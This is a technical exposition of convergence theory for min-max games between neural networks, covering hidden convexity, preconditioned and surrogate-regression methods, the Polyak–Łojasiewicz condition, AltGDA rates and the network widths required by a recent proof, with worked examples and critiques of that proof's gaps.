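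As stated, then, the three theorems don't apply to any map. A natural fix is to require the bound on σ_min only along the training path, as Mladenovic and colleagues do with their rank condition. But then one must also prove that training stays where the bound holds.

Sakos and colleagues found that PHGD converged at a geometric rate in experiments on four small games: matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors, a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors, and a game in which 30 players each decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. Plain gradient descent was slower and more erratic on matching pennies, and in the bar game it stayed at a constant distance from the equilibrium.

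These tests are easier than training two networks. Each player trained only the one or five numbers it fed into a network with fixed random weights. Sakos and colleagues also made each game strongly monotone by adding a penalty for distance from the equilibrium. The penalty doesn't change the equilibrium, but using it requires knowing the equilibrium in advance.

### Setting a target and regressing toward it

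The preconditioned step missed its target in the sigmoid example because it relied on a single straight-line approximation. D'Orazio and colleagues keep the target fixed and let the network take as many steps toward it as it needs. Write w for the weights of both players together and z(w) for their outputs. One round of their method goes as follows:

1. Compute the current outputs z_t and the gradients g(z_t).
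2. Set the target y = z_t − ηg(z_t), where gradient descent-ascent on the outputs would go.
3. Lower the surrogate loss ½‖z(w) − y‖² with any optimizer, starting from the current weights.
4. Stop when the surrogate loss is accurate enough, and start again from the new outputs.

The third step is ordinary regression, because the target y stays fixed during the round, and deep learning has good tools for regression. If the networks cannot reach y, the best fit is the nearest output they can reach or approach. The analysis assumes that the closure of the set of reachable outputs is convex.

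The earlier methods, GDA and PHGD, each take a single step on the surrogate loss. GDA takes a gradient step, while PHGD takes a Gauss–Newton step, which replaces the network with its linear approximation and solves the resulting regression exactly. In the sigmoid example, the target was 0.934 and the first Gauss–Newton step reached 0.781. Three more steps toward the same target reached 0.897, 0.928 and 0.934.

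How accurately must each regression be solved? D'Orazio and colleagues measure accuracy by a number α, where a round must reduce the surrogate loss, counted from its lowest possible value, to at most α² times what it was at the start. Suppose the game is strongly monotone with modulus μ, and that g changes by at most B times as much as the outputs do. Suppose also that the solution does not lie on the edge of the reachable set. Then the outputs converge geometrically if

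α < μ/B

and the step size η is small enough. With α at most μ/(2B) and η = 2μ/(5B²), the squared distance to the solution falls by a factor of at least 1 − μ²/(5B²) per round.

Minimization tolerates larger errors, because any α below 1 guarantees progress. The error is then shorter than the intended step, so the actual step still points partly downhill and the loss falls. A game has no shared loss to lower, so progress is measured by the distance to the solution, and much of each step goes around the solution rather than toward it. At distance d from the solution, the inward part of the step may be as small as ημd, while the error may be as large as αηBd. If αB exceeds μ, the error can cancel all the inward movement.

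Their counterexample is again the game uv + u²/2 − v²/2, where the correct step is −η(u + v, v − u). If each regression is inexact and the outputs instead move by −η(v, −u), the error is η(u, v). Its length is 1/√2 of the correct step's length, so every round cuts the surrogate loss in half. But the actual step is the one gradient descent-ascent would take on uv, and the outputs spiral outward for every step size. Here μ = 1 and B = √2, so the error ratio of 1/√2 equals the limit μ/B, and any greater accuracy would give convergence.

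The requirement becomes very strict when the game has little curvature. If the two squared terms have a coefficient of 0.005 instead of ½, μ is 0.01 and B is about 1, so each regression must remove more than 99.99% of its loss to satisfy the theorem.

The number of optimizer steps this takes depends on the network. If the singular values of J stay well away from zero and the network is smooth, gradient descent reduces the surrogate loss by a constant factor per step, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. In general, regression with a neural network is nonconvex, and gradient descent can get stuck. D'Orazio and colleagues rely on the observation that large networks can fit even random labels. When the data are sampled randomly, their theorem assumes the networks can produce any output and guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution.

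They compared the methods on the hidden matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors games of Sakos and colleagues. On matching pennies, taking ten gradient steps per round beat PHGD, and only the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which adds damping to Gauss–Newton, beat both. When they raised η tenfold, PHGD diverged, while a version with shorter Gauss–Newton steps still converged. In both games, taking 100 gradient steps per round fitted the target better than taking ten but needed more rounds to reach the equilibrium. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient accuracy, not the best one. A perfect fit only reproduces gradient descent-ascent on the outputs, and other paths to the solution can be shorter.

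Their largest experiments were in reinforcement learning and had no second player. A network learned to predict the future reward of a fixed policy for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. The standard method, TD(0), moves each prediction one step toward the observed reward plus the network's next prediction, then recomputes the target. This problem is also strongly monotone in the outputs, but it can't be written as minimizing a fixed loss. Across 20 runs, taking several steps before recomputing the target gave lower errors than TD(0), with less data and less computing time. About 50 steps was a good compromise. The extra steps added little time because running the simulator took most of it. This advantage would shrink in a game whose gradients are quick to compute.

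### What the correction costs

A network with a million weights has a matrix JᵀJ with 10¹² entries, or about four terabytes at four bytes each. When there are fewer outputs than weights, one can invert the smaller matrix JJᵀ instead, because (JᵀJ)⁺Jᵀ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁺. With 10 outputs per example, JJᵀ has a manageable 10⁸ entries for 1,000 training examples but an unmanageable 10¹⁴ for a million. Gidel named matrix inversion as the main obstacle to using these flows, along with the need for gradients over the full dataset.

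One approximation he mentioned is K-FAC, which natural-gradient methods already use to replace the large matrix with products of smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices with a million entries each replace a block with 10¹² entries. The convergence theorems above do not cover this approximation. It calls for caution because an error that would only slow down minimization can make a game diverge, as in the counterexample of D'Orazio and colleagues.

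Most people who train GANs use Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients without using J. In the same talk, Gidel reported GAN experiments in which an update with the plain gradient's direction and Adam's length worked as well as Adam, and normalizing the gradient to a fixed length gave similar results. Normalizing corrects only part of the distortion. For a player with one output, plain training multiplies the output's speed by J², and normalizing the gradient leaves one factor of J. At θ = 4 in the sigmoid example, the multiplier is then 0.018 instead of 0.0003. With many outputs, a single rescaling cannot change their relative speeds.

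The surrogate method avoids large matrices because it needs only the gradient of a squared error. But every method here needs access to the outputs in which the loss is convex. A standard GAN generator does not provide them, because it produces images without computing their probabilities. The correction is much easier to apply to a discriminator, or to a policy that outputs the probability of each action.

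Preconditioning also causes trouble when J loses rank. In the earlier trap, u = 2 + 3θ² − θ³ and the second player holds v = 2. At θ = 0, J is zero, so the preconditioner is zero and the weight does not move. At θ = 0.01, J is 0.06, and a preconditioned step with step size 0.1 moves θ to −6.7, where u is about 436. Levenberg–Marquardt limits the step by replacing (JᵀJ)⁺ with (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹. With λ = 0.1, θ moves only to −0.22 and u to 2.16.

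Damping prevents the explosion, but the iterate remains stuck at θ = 0. The surrogate method can get stuck there too. Its target is u = 1.6, which a weight near 3.04 would produce, but θ = 0 is a local minimum of the regression, so a gradient-based optimizer that starts there stays there.

*Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence* (2026) has since extended hidden convexity to online learning, where losses arrive one after another. For games between neural networks, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis look for widths and starting weights at which ordinary AltGDA converges without a preconditioner.

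## From convexity in outputs to gradients that never vanish early

Plain gradient training changes the weights along Jᵀg, which can be tiny even when g, the gradient of the loss in the outputs, is large. A convergence proof without a preconditioner therefore has to show that the weight gradient stays large until the loss reaches its minimum. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, or PL condition, which Boris Polyak proposed in 1963, expresses this as an inequality. A function f with minimum value f\* satisfies it with modulus ν > 0 if

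‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ 2ν(f(θ) − f\*) for every θ.

The gradient can then vanish only at a global minimum, but f doesn't have to be convex. For example, x² + 3 sin² x curves downward at x = π/2, yet its slope is zero only at its minimum, x = 0. The earlier trap, u = 2 + 3θ² − θ³ with the second player at v = 2, violates the condition because at θ = 0 the slope is zero while the loss is 8 above its minimum.

Suppose the gradient of f changes by at most S times as much as the weights do. A gradient step of size η, with η at most 1/S, then lowers f by at least (η/2)‖∇f‖². By the PL condition this is at least ην(f(θ) − f\*), so

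f(θ_new) − f\* ≤ (1 − ην)(f(θ) − f\*)

With η = 1/S, the excess loss f − f\* shrinks by a factor of at least e, about 2.7, every S/ν steps.

### Deriving the condition

Let f(θ) = L(F(θ)), where u = F(θ) is the current output and L is μ-strongly convex in the output. Let L\* be the minimum of L over all outputs.

1. By strong convexity, L(u′) ≥ L(u) + g · (u′ − u) + (μ/2)‖u′ − u‖² for every output u′.
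2. The right side is smallest at u′ = u − g/μ, where it equals L(u) − ‖g‖²/(2μ). L\* cannot be lower than that, so ‖g‖² ≥ 2μ(L(u) − L\*).
3. By the chain rule, ∇f = Jᵀg. If J has full row rank, ‖Jᵀg‖ ≥ σ_min‖g‖ for every g.
4. Together, ‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ σ_min²‖g‖² ≥ 2μσ_min²(L(u) − L\*).

If some weights produce the output that minimizes L, then f\* = L\*, and the last line is the PL inequality with ν = μσ_min². If no weights produce it, J cannot have full row rank at the best available weights, because if it did, a small change in the weights would lower the loss further.

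Full row rank requires at least as many weights as outputs. With fewer weights, σ_min is zero, so some nonzero g gives Jᵀg = 0 and the third line fails.

For linear maps, a weaker condition is enough. L(Aθ) satisfies the PL condition for any nonzero matrix A, with the smallest nonzero singular value of A in place of σ_min. The outputs always stay in the range of A, so the part of g that Aᵀ removes is irrelevant. This argument doesn't apply to a nonlinear network, because the directions in which its outputs can move change with the weights.

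### A saturated sigmoid

For a single output q = sigmoid(θ), the loss (q − ½)²/2 is strongly convex in q with μ = 1. At q = 0.5, the sigmoid's slope J = q(1 − q) is 0.25 and μσ_min² is 0.0625. At q = 0.001, where θ is about −6.9, the slope is about 0.001 and μσ_min² is about 10⁻⁶. The loss there is 0.1245, close to its upper limit, but its gradient in θ has magnitude only 0.0005.

As θ falls further, the slope goes to zero, so no single ν works for every θ. On a path from q = 0.001 to the solution, the largest valid ν is about 10⁻⁶. For this loss S is 0.0625, so the general bound guarantees a 2.7-fold reduction in about 63,000 steps. Gradient descent with step size 1/S = 16 takes only about 130 steps to bring q up to 0.25, and few after that, because the slope grows as q rises. The bound is loose because it uses the smallest slope on the path for every step.

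### Two players

Let ℓ(θ, φ) = L(F(θ), G(φ)) be the loss in the weights of both players. It satisfies the two-sided PL condition if, for all θ and φ,

‖∇_θ ℓ‖² ≥ 2ν_θ (ℓ(θ, φ) − min over θ′ of ℓ(θ′, φ))

‖∇_φ ℓ‖² ≥ 2ν_φ (max over φ′ of ℓ(θ, φ′) − ℓ(θ, φ))

The derivation above applies to each player when the other's weights are fixed. A hidden strongly convex-concave game with moduli μ_θ and μ_φ therefore has ν_θ = μ_θσ_min², with σ_min taken from the first player's Jacobian, and ν_φ = μ_φσ_min², with σ_min taken from the second's. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis base their analysis on these two moduli. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for constrained weights, because a policy's action probabilities must add up to one.

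The two expressions in brackets add up to the duality gap, so the condition gives

gap ≤ ‖∇_θ ℓ‖²/(2ν_θ) + ‖∇_φ ℓ‖²/(2ν_φ)

If both gradients have length 0.01 and both moduli are 1, the gap is at most 0.0001. If the moduli are 10⁻⁶, the same gradients only bound the gap by 100. Small gradients are therefore weak evidence of convergence unless we know σ_min is well above zero.

The bound also explains why three kinds of solution coincide under the two-sided PL condition. At a stationary point both gradients are zero, so the gap is zero and the point is a saddle point. Every saddle point is a global minimax point, meaning that θ minimizes the worst-case loss

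m(θ) = max over φ of ℓ(θ, φ)

and φ is a best reply to θ. At a global minimax point, in turn, both gradients vanish, because the slope of m equals the slope of ℓ in θ at any best reply. In a hidden game whose Jacobians have full row rank, such a point is also a von Neumann solution, since Jᵀg = 0 then implies g = 0. None of this guarantees that a solution exists, which is a separate assumption.

### How AltGDA converges under the condition

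Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020), in *Global Convergence and Variance Reduction for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, proved that AltGDA reaches a saddle point of any smooth loss that has one and satisfies the two-sided PL condition. A proof for minimization can follow the loss downhill, but in a game the second player keeps pushing the loss back up. Yang and colleagues instead follow a potential that mixes two gaps:

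P = (m(θ) − m\*) + (1/10)(m(θ) − ℓ(θ, φ))

The difference m(θ) − m\*, where m\* is the minimum of m, measures how far the first player is from the best worst-case loss. The reply gap, m(θ) − ℓ(θ, φ), measures what the second player could gain by switching to a best reply. Neither can be negative, and both are zero only at a global minimax point.

The preprint, *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2020), spells out the proof. The worst-case loss m itself satisfies the PL condition with modulus ν_θ. If the second player always gave a best reply, the first player would be doing gradient descent on m, and m(θ) − m\* would shrink geometrically. In AltGDA the reply is not the best one, so the first player follows a slightly wrong slope. But the squared error in that slope is at most 2S²/ν_φ times the reply gap. The second player's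 step shrinks the reply gap, while the first player's step can widen it again. If the first player moves slowly enough, the shrinking wins and P falls in every round. The step sizes

η_θ = ν_φ²/(18S³) and η_φ = 1/S

achieve this, where S now bounds how fast both players' gradients change. After t rounds,

P_t ≤ (1 − ν_θν_φ²/(36S³))ᵗ P₀

and the weights converge to a saddle point at a matching geometric rate.

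This theorem doesn't require convexity in the weights, but its bound on the number of rounds can be very large. If both moduli equal ν, this bound grows as κ³, where κ = S/ν. On strongly convex-concave losses, GDA needs a number of steps proportional to κ², and methods that take the gradient at a look-ahead point need a number proportional to κ. Yang and colleagues conjecture that AltGDA cannot improve on κ³ without a change to the algorithm.

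*Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-PŁ Minimax Optimization* (2026) suggests that some of the extra computation is unavoidable. It studies games in which only the maximizing player satisfies a PL condition and the goal is a stationary point, and proves that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to κ. If the loss is strongly concave for that player, √κ is enough, up to logarithms. The lower bound for PL games is for the worst case over all PL losses, so hidden convexity might make a particular game easier.

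The theorem can also be very pessimistic. Yang and colleagues test the function

x² + 3 sin² x sin² y − 4y² − 10 sin² y

which is neither convex in x nor concave in y. The proof in the preprint gives it moduli of 1/16 and 1/14. With S = 28, the theorem promises a 2.7-fold reduction of P in about 2.5 billion rounds. In their experiments, both GDA and AltGDA converged within 1,000 iterations.

In practice, training uses gradients estimated from random samples of data. For such gradients, Yang and colleagues guarantee convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution when step sizes are constant. Step sizes that shrink like 1/t remove the remaining error, but P then falls only like 1/t, with a constant that grows like κ⁵.

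The saturated sigmoid shows what this dependence on the modulus means for a hidden game. Suppose both players have sigmoid outputs at the same q, with μ = 1 for each and S = 1. If the moduli at that q were the smallest on the training path, the theorem would give:

| Output q | Modulus μσ_min² | First player's step size | Rounds for a 2.7-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁵ |
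| 0.1 | 0.0081 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.8 × 10⁷ |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The modulus is proportional to the square of the slope, and the rate is proportional to the cube of the modulus. Halving both players' slopes therefore multiplies the number of rounds by 64.

### Alternation and unequal speeds

The proof relies both on alternation and on a slow first player. Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of alternation on

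log(1 + eˣ) + 3xy − log(1 + eʸ)

where GDA can diverge while AltGDA converges. The saddle point is near (0.15, −0.18), and close to it GDA converges too if its steps are small. Farther out, the two logarithms are nearly straight lines and pull inward with a roughly constant force, while the outward drift from 3xy grows with distance. With a step size of 0.025, every GDA step from more than about 8 units away leads farther out. AltGDA avoids most of this drift, as it does on xy.

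This function illustrates alternation but not the theorem, because it is convex-concave and violates the two-sided PL condition. At y = 1, for instance, the loss falls without limit as x goes to −∞, so it has no minimum from which to measure excess loss.

The difference in speed matters at least as much. Since ν_φ cannot exceed S, the theorem's step size for the first player is at most 1/18 of the second player's. Yang and colleagues observed that training with equal step sizes may fail to reach a saddle point, even when the steps are small. *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (Mourrat, 2026) confirmed the problem when both players move at equal speed in the continuous flow, the limit of very small steps. Mourrat constructed a smooth function on a square that satisfies the two-sided PL condition and has a single saddle point at the centre, but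 the flow from a region of starting points circles that point forever.

Near the centre, Mourrat's function is (γ/2)x² + xy − (γ/2)y² with γ ≈ 0.25, so the flow spirals inward from nearby starts. Farther out, he changes the function so that the flow preserves a certain measure of distance from the centre and follows closed paths. Even a variant that is strongly convex in x behaves this way. Mourrat expects similar behaviour from GDA with finite steps but leaves the proof to future work. With equal, very small steps, AltGDA follows the same flow closely for a long time, so alternation alone does not solve the problem.

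Does the counterexample apply to hidden games? Mourrat's function has one weight per player, so full row rank allows only one output per player, u = F(θ) and v = G(φ), with slopes F′ and G′ that are never zero. Under the equal-speed flow, the outputs move with velocities

u̇ = −(F′)² ∂L/∂u and v̇ = (G′)² ∂L/∂v

Let (u\*, v\*) be the solution, and define a distorted distance to it,

H = ∫ (s − u\*)/(F′)² ds + ∫ (s − v\*)/(G′)² ds

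where the integrals run from u\* to u and from v\* to v, with each slope taken at the weight that produces the output s. When H changes along the flow, the squared slopes cancel:

dH/dt = −(u − u\*) ∂L/∂u + (v − v\*) ∂L/∂v

If L is strongly convex-concave, the right side is negative everywhere except at the solution. H therefore keeps decreasing along the flow, which can never return to an earlier point. This means Mourrat's function cannot be a hidden strongly convex-concave game with full-row-rank Jacobians. When the proof replaces hidden convexity with the PL condition, it discards information that would rule out these cycles. But with several outputs per player, JJᵀ can rotate the gradient as well as rescale it, so the calculation no longer works in general.

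### Rank collapse

The main objection to this approach is that hidden convexity provides μ but does not give a lower bound on σ_min. The theorem needs moduli that hold at all weights, or at least along the entire training path. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis call the failure of this assumption rank collapse, and point out that real networks can come close to it even after a good random initialization. As σ_min approaches zero, so does the guaranteed convergence rate.

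This can happen even with more weights than outputs. Let u = θ₁θ₂ be the single output of a two-layer linear network with two weights and input 1, and let the loss be (u − 1)²/2. Then J = (θ₂, θ₁), so σ_min is the distance of the weights from (0, 0). Suppose the weights start at (0.5, −0.5), where σ_min is 0.71 and the loss is 0.78. Gradient descent with small steps lowers the loss steadily, but each step moves both weights toward zero by the same amount. They converge to (0, 0), where σ_min is zero and the loss is still 0.5, even though the weights (1, 1) would give a loss of zero.

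Here the loss is strongly convex in the output, the solution is reachable, and J has full row rank at the start, yet training stops at the wrong point. If training starts slightly off the line θ₁ = −θ₂, it eventually escapes, but if it starts close enough to the line, it first passes near (0, 0), where σ_min is almost zero and progress is very slow.

One response is to weaken the condition. *A first-order method for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems under a local Kurdyka-Lojasiewicz condition* (2025) uses a generalization of the PL inequality that needs to hold only in a region of the maximizing player's variables, and this region may depend on the other player's variables. This covers more games, but the region may shrink as the algorithm approaches a stationary point, so the difficulty can return near the end of training.

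Another response is to keep the PL condition and prove that training never leaves a region where σ_min is large. The theorem of Yang and colleagues implies that the length of the steps shrinks geometrically while its moduli hold, so the weights travel a total distance of at most a constant times √P₀, where the constant depends on the moduli. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use wide networks to make this distance smaller than the radius of a region around the starting weights in which both Jacobians stay well conditioned.

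## How wide two competing networks must be

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis carry out this plan for networks with one hidden layer. To their knowledge, theirs is the first convergence guarantee for min-max games between such networks. The first player is

F(x) = W₂ψ(W₁x)

where x is an input with d coordinates, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and the activation function ψ acts on each hidden unit separately. The number of hidden units, k, is the width of the network. The second player, G, has the same form and its own weights. Each player has n fixed inputs of length 1, and the loss is

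L = Σ ℓ(F(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ F(xᵢ)ᵀAᵢⱼG(x′ⱼ) − Σ ℓ(G(x′ⱼ), y′ⱼ)

The individual losses ℓ must be strongly convex in the outputs. A typical choice is the squared error (μ/2)‖F(x) − y‖², which has modulus μ. The players affect each other only through the middle term, the coupling, which is linear in each player's outputs and has fixed matrices Aᵢⱼ. With one example and one output per player, targets of 0, μ = 1 and A = 1, the game becomes the earlier example uv + u²/2 − v²/2.

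The activation function ψ must be smooth, which rules out ReLU, and must equal 0 at 0. It also cannot be odd, which rules out tanh. If its input shrinks by a factor τ, its output must shrink by a factor that lies between two fixed powers of τ. The softplus function log(1 + eᵃ), shifted down by log 2, meets all these conditions. GeLU, the usual example in the paper, fails the last one. GeLU(−5) is about −0.0000014 and GeLU(−1) is about −0.16, so shrinking the input by a factor of 5 makes the output about 100,000 times larger in magnitude. The proof needs this condition only to handle different scales of starting weights, so the failure may be repairable.

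### Conditioning at the start

The proof begins with σ_min at random Gaussian weights. In a network with one output, the derivative of F(xᵢ) with respect to the j-th output weight in W₂ is the activation of hidden unit j on input xᵢ. Each hidden unit's output weight therefore contributes one column to J, with one entry per example. These columns are random and independent because the hidden units start with independent weights. With these columns alone, the tangent kernel JJᵀ is a sum of k contributions, one per hidden unit. It is about k times the average contribution, so the singular values of J grow like √k. Including the derivatives with respect to W₁ can only increase σ_min.

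This works only if the average contribution has no zero eigenvalue, which depends on the inputs. For example, among the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the last is 0.71 times the sum of the other two, so a network with a linear activation would give it 0.71 times the sum of their outputs, at any width. With a nonlinear activation, the output also depends on products of coordinates. For these three inputs, the lists (x₁², x₁x₂, x₂²) are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (½, ½, ½), and none is a linear combination of the others. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis assume that the matrix of such products has a smallest singular value above some constant. An input with d coordinates has about d²/2 pairwise products, so at most about d²/2 inputs can have linearly independent lists. Larger datasets need products of three or more coordinates.

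With high probability, σ_min is then about √k and σ_max, the largest singular value of J, is about √(nk), ignoring constants and logarithms. The extra factor of √n in σ_max comes from activations with a nonzero average. If every hidden unit is active on average, raising all the output weights moves all n outputs together.

### A ball around the starting weights

When the weights move, J changes by at most β times the distance they move. Since σ_min can fall by no more than J changes, it stays above half its starting value as long as the weights stay within a distance

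R = σ_min/(2β)

of where they began. The constant β is of the same order as σ_max(X), the largest singular value of the matrix of inputs, which is about √(n/d) if the inputs point in random directions. This doesn't depend on the width, so R grows like √k.

A wider network has a larger safe region, and its weights also don't need to move as far. Suppose k hidden units all have activation 1 on some input, and we want to raise the output by 1. Raising each output weight by 1/k is enough, and the distance moved is √k × 1/k = 1/√k. That is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000.

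It remains to show that AltGDA keeps the weights inside the ball throughout training. While they are inside, σ_min is at least half its starting value, so both PL moduli are at least a quarter of theirs. By the theorem of Yang and colleagues, the total length of the steps is then at most a constant times √P₀, where P₀ is the potential at the start. If this bound is less than R, the weights never leave the ball, because leaving at some step T would require the steps up to T to total at least R.

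Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis bound P₀ using the gradients at the start, and arrive at the condition

‖∇_θ ℓ‖ + ‖∇_φ ℓ‖ ≲ R²/8

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant". By the chain rule, each gradient is at most σ_max(J) times the gradient in output space. To keep the latter small, they start with small outputs. If the entries of W₁ and W₂ have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ with σ₁σ₂ at most about 1/√(dk), the n outputs together have length about √(n/d), and the gradient in output space is about μ times as long. The condition becomes

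√(nk) × μ√(n/d) ≲ k × d/n

The left side grows like √k and the right side like k, so a wide enough network satisfies the inequality. Solving for k gives k ≳ μ²n⁴/d³.

The paper then assumes that n is about d², which turns n⁴/d³ into n³/d. Theorem 3.8 says that if each network has a width of at least order

μ²n³/d

up to logarithms, AltGDA with suitable fixed step sizes converges to a saddle point at a geometric rate, with high probability over the random starting weights. The μ in the formula is each player's own modulus.

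Although strong convexity helps convergence, the required width grows with μ² because a larger μ makes the starting gradients larger. The coupling term also contributes to these gradients, and the proof requires a width of order n³/d for it, whatever the value of μ.

### A billion hidden units

For 10,000 examples with 1,000 coordinates each and μ = 1, n³/d is 10⁹. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each network needs a billion hidden units and about a trillion weights. If each network has one output, that is about 100 million weights for each of the 10,000 output values it has to fit.

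This example also shows how much the n³/d estimate depends on the assumption that n is about d². Here d² is a million, 100 times larger than n, and the formula n⁴/d³ from the proof gives only 10⁷ hidden units. If n is much larger than d², n³/d is too small rather than too large, so the formula from the proof is safer.

A width of n³/d also assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over directions. For inputs of length 1 about which nothing else is known, σ_max(X) can be as large as √n, which raises the required width to order n⁴, or 10¹⁶ hidden units in the example. σ_max(X) is at least √n times the length of the mean input vector, so it is of order √n whenever the inputs share a common direction. Images with only positive pixel values share one unless one subtracts the average image first. Even the n⁴ bound requires that the inputs be distinguishable by the products of their coordinates,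 so it does not cover duplicated inputs.

The geometric rate can also be extremely slow. In the theorem of Yang and colleagues, the potential falls by a factor of 2.7 about every 36κ³ rounds, where κ is the ratio of the smoothness constant S to the PL modulus. For these networks S grows like σ_max² and the modulus like σ_min², so κ is about n when the losses are well conditioned. With n = 10,000, each 2.7-fold reduction takes about 4 × 10¹³ rounds, each using the full dataset. Widening the networks doesn't reduce κ, because σ_max² and σ_min² grow together.

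### Gaps in the published proof

The constant in the path-length bound is about κ³/√ν, where ν is the PL modulus, so it can be very large. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis try to remove it by shrinking the first player's step size, but smaller steps do not shorten the path. Gradient descent on θ²/2 from θ = 1 travels a distance of 1 for any step size up to 1, and smaller steps only take longer. The calculation in their appendix shortens the first player's steps but keeps the geometric rate of the longer ones. It also drops a term for the second player's steps, which the first player's step size does not affect.

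The overall strategy still works at some finite width, because κ does not depend on the width and ν grows like k, so the bound on the path falls like 1/√k while R grows like √k. But the required width may not be n³/d. Keeping the constants gives a rough estimate of κ³n/d, which becomes n⁴/d when κ is about n. In the example this is 10¹³ hidden units.

The paper's argument has two smaller problems. It calculates the ball's radius from the larger σ_min of the two networks and the smaller β, but keeping both networks well conditioned requires the smaller of their two radii. If the networks have similar sizes and data, this changes only the constants. The appendix also assumes without proof that the saddle point lies inside the ball. This should hold for wide networks, because the required movement shrinks with width.

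### Why the bound is larger than for minimization

A single network that only has to fit its training data can be much narrower. In a talk on the paper, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis compare their n³ bound with the n^(3/2) bound that Song and colleagues proved in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021). For 10,000 examples, n^(3/2) is a million hidden units, a thousandth of n³/d. The paper itself gives n^(3/2) in its appendix but order n in its introduction, and cites work on deep networks in which as few as √n neurons, here 100, can be enough.

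Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis attribute the difference to what counts as a solution. In minimization, a low loss means that training is close to its goal. The loss at the solution of a game can be any number, so training must instead find a point where both players' gradients are zero.

The formulas suggest a more technical reason. For a single network with squared error, the PL condition bounds the path of gradient flow by ‖r‖/σ_min, where r is the error of the outputs at the start. The path fits inside the ball if

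2β‖r‖ ≤ σ_min²

The condition for games, written in the same way, is

β²σ_max(J)‖g‖ ≲ σ_min²

where g is the gradient in output space. The new factor σ_max(J) is about √(nk). It grows with the width, so k must be much larger before the right side wins. This factor appears because the proof bounds the potential using the gradients in the weights. Hidden strong convexity also bounds it by a multiple of ‖g‖²/μ, with no σ_max(J) at all. At least part of the gap may therefore come from the method of proof.

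The comparison is also between two upper bounds, so it doesn't show that games need wider networks. That would require a lower bound, meaning a proof that there is some game on which all narrower networks fail. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list whether their width is necessary as an open question.

### Does training stay lazy?

Researchers call training "lazy" when the weights of a wide network move so little that J barely changes. The outputs are then almost linear in the weights, and the tangent kernel K stays almost fixed. Much of the theory of wide networks uses the limit of infinite width, in which K is exactly constant. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis say they avoid this regime, known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime.

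The theorem gives a finite width instead of relying on the infinite limit, and its proof allows the singular values of J to vary between half and one and a half times their starting bounds. But as in the lazy regime, training succeeds because the weights stay close to their starting point.

At the widths in the theorem, a network like the one in the example with a billion hidden units is lazy for all practical purposes. Ignoring constants, σ_min is √(10⁹), about 32,000, and β is √10, about 3, so R is about 5,000. The outputs start with a total length of about 3 and need to move by a similar amount. If training takes a fairly direct route, the weights move about 3/32,000, or 0.0001. J then changes by at most 0.0003, about a hundred-millionth of σ_min.

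A convex function of a linear map is convex. So if the outputs are almost linear in the weights, a loss that is convex-concave in the outputs is also almost convex-concave in the weights, at least in the region where training takes place. The theorem therefore shows that enough width makes the nonconvexity almost disappear near the starting weights. It doesn't show how gradient training copes with nonconvexity when the weights move far.

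The proof requires a small P₀, which Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note means that the starting weights are already "*mildly close* to equilibrium". In a wide network, "close" refers to distance in the weights relative to R, and the outputs can still be clearly wrong. But the proof does not apply if the weights must move far to reach an equilibrium, for instance because the hidden units must learn to respond to different features of the input. Hidden layers in practical networks often change substantially during training, which may be important to the networks' success, and a theory that holds these layers nearly fixed leaves this out.

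### Games over inputs instead of weights

The paper also treats a game in which the weights are random and fixed, and the players choose the inputs. One motivation is adversarial attacks on trained networks. Another is the set of experiments by Sakos and colleagues, whose players also controlled the inputs of fixed random networks. Writing θ and φ for the two inputs, the loss is

F(θ)ᵀAG(φ) + (ε/2)‖F(θ)‖² − (ε/2)‖G(φ)‖²

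By Theorem 3.5, AltGDA reaches an ε-saddle point, a pair with a duality gap of at most ε, with high probability over the random weights. Each network must have at least 256 times as many hidden units as inputs, and at least 256 times as many as outputs. The weights must also have small variances, which depend on the width and on A. According to the paper, AltGDA takes about (1/ε) log(1/ε) steps.

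This setting has no dataset, so the required width does not grow with dataset size. The Jacobian now has one row per output and one column per input coordinate, so adding hidden units does not add columns. A network with more outputs than inputs therefore has σ_min = 0 at any width.

The game in the theorem is also easier than it looks, because one solution is known without any training. In output space, its saddle point is F = 0 and G = 0 for every A. Since GeLU(0) = 0, both networks output zero when their inputs are zero, so θ = 0 and φ = 0 is always a solution.

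The supporting lemma also contains an error. By the chain rule, J is the product of W₂, a diagonal matrix of slopes, and W₁. The lemma bounds σ_min from below by the product of the three matrices' smallest singular values. That rule fails when the first matrix is wide and the last is tall, as they are here. For example, the row (1, 0) and the column with entries 0 and 1 each have singular value 1, but their product is 0. For a network with one input and one output, J is a sum of k random terms that average to zero, so its typical size grows like √k, but the lemma's lower bound grows like k. A similar theorem may still hold when there are more inputs than outputs, but the conditions on the variances would have to change.

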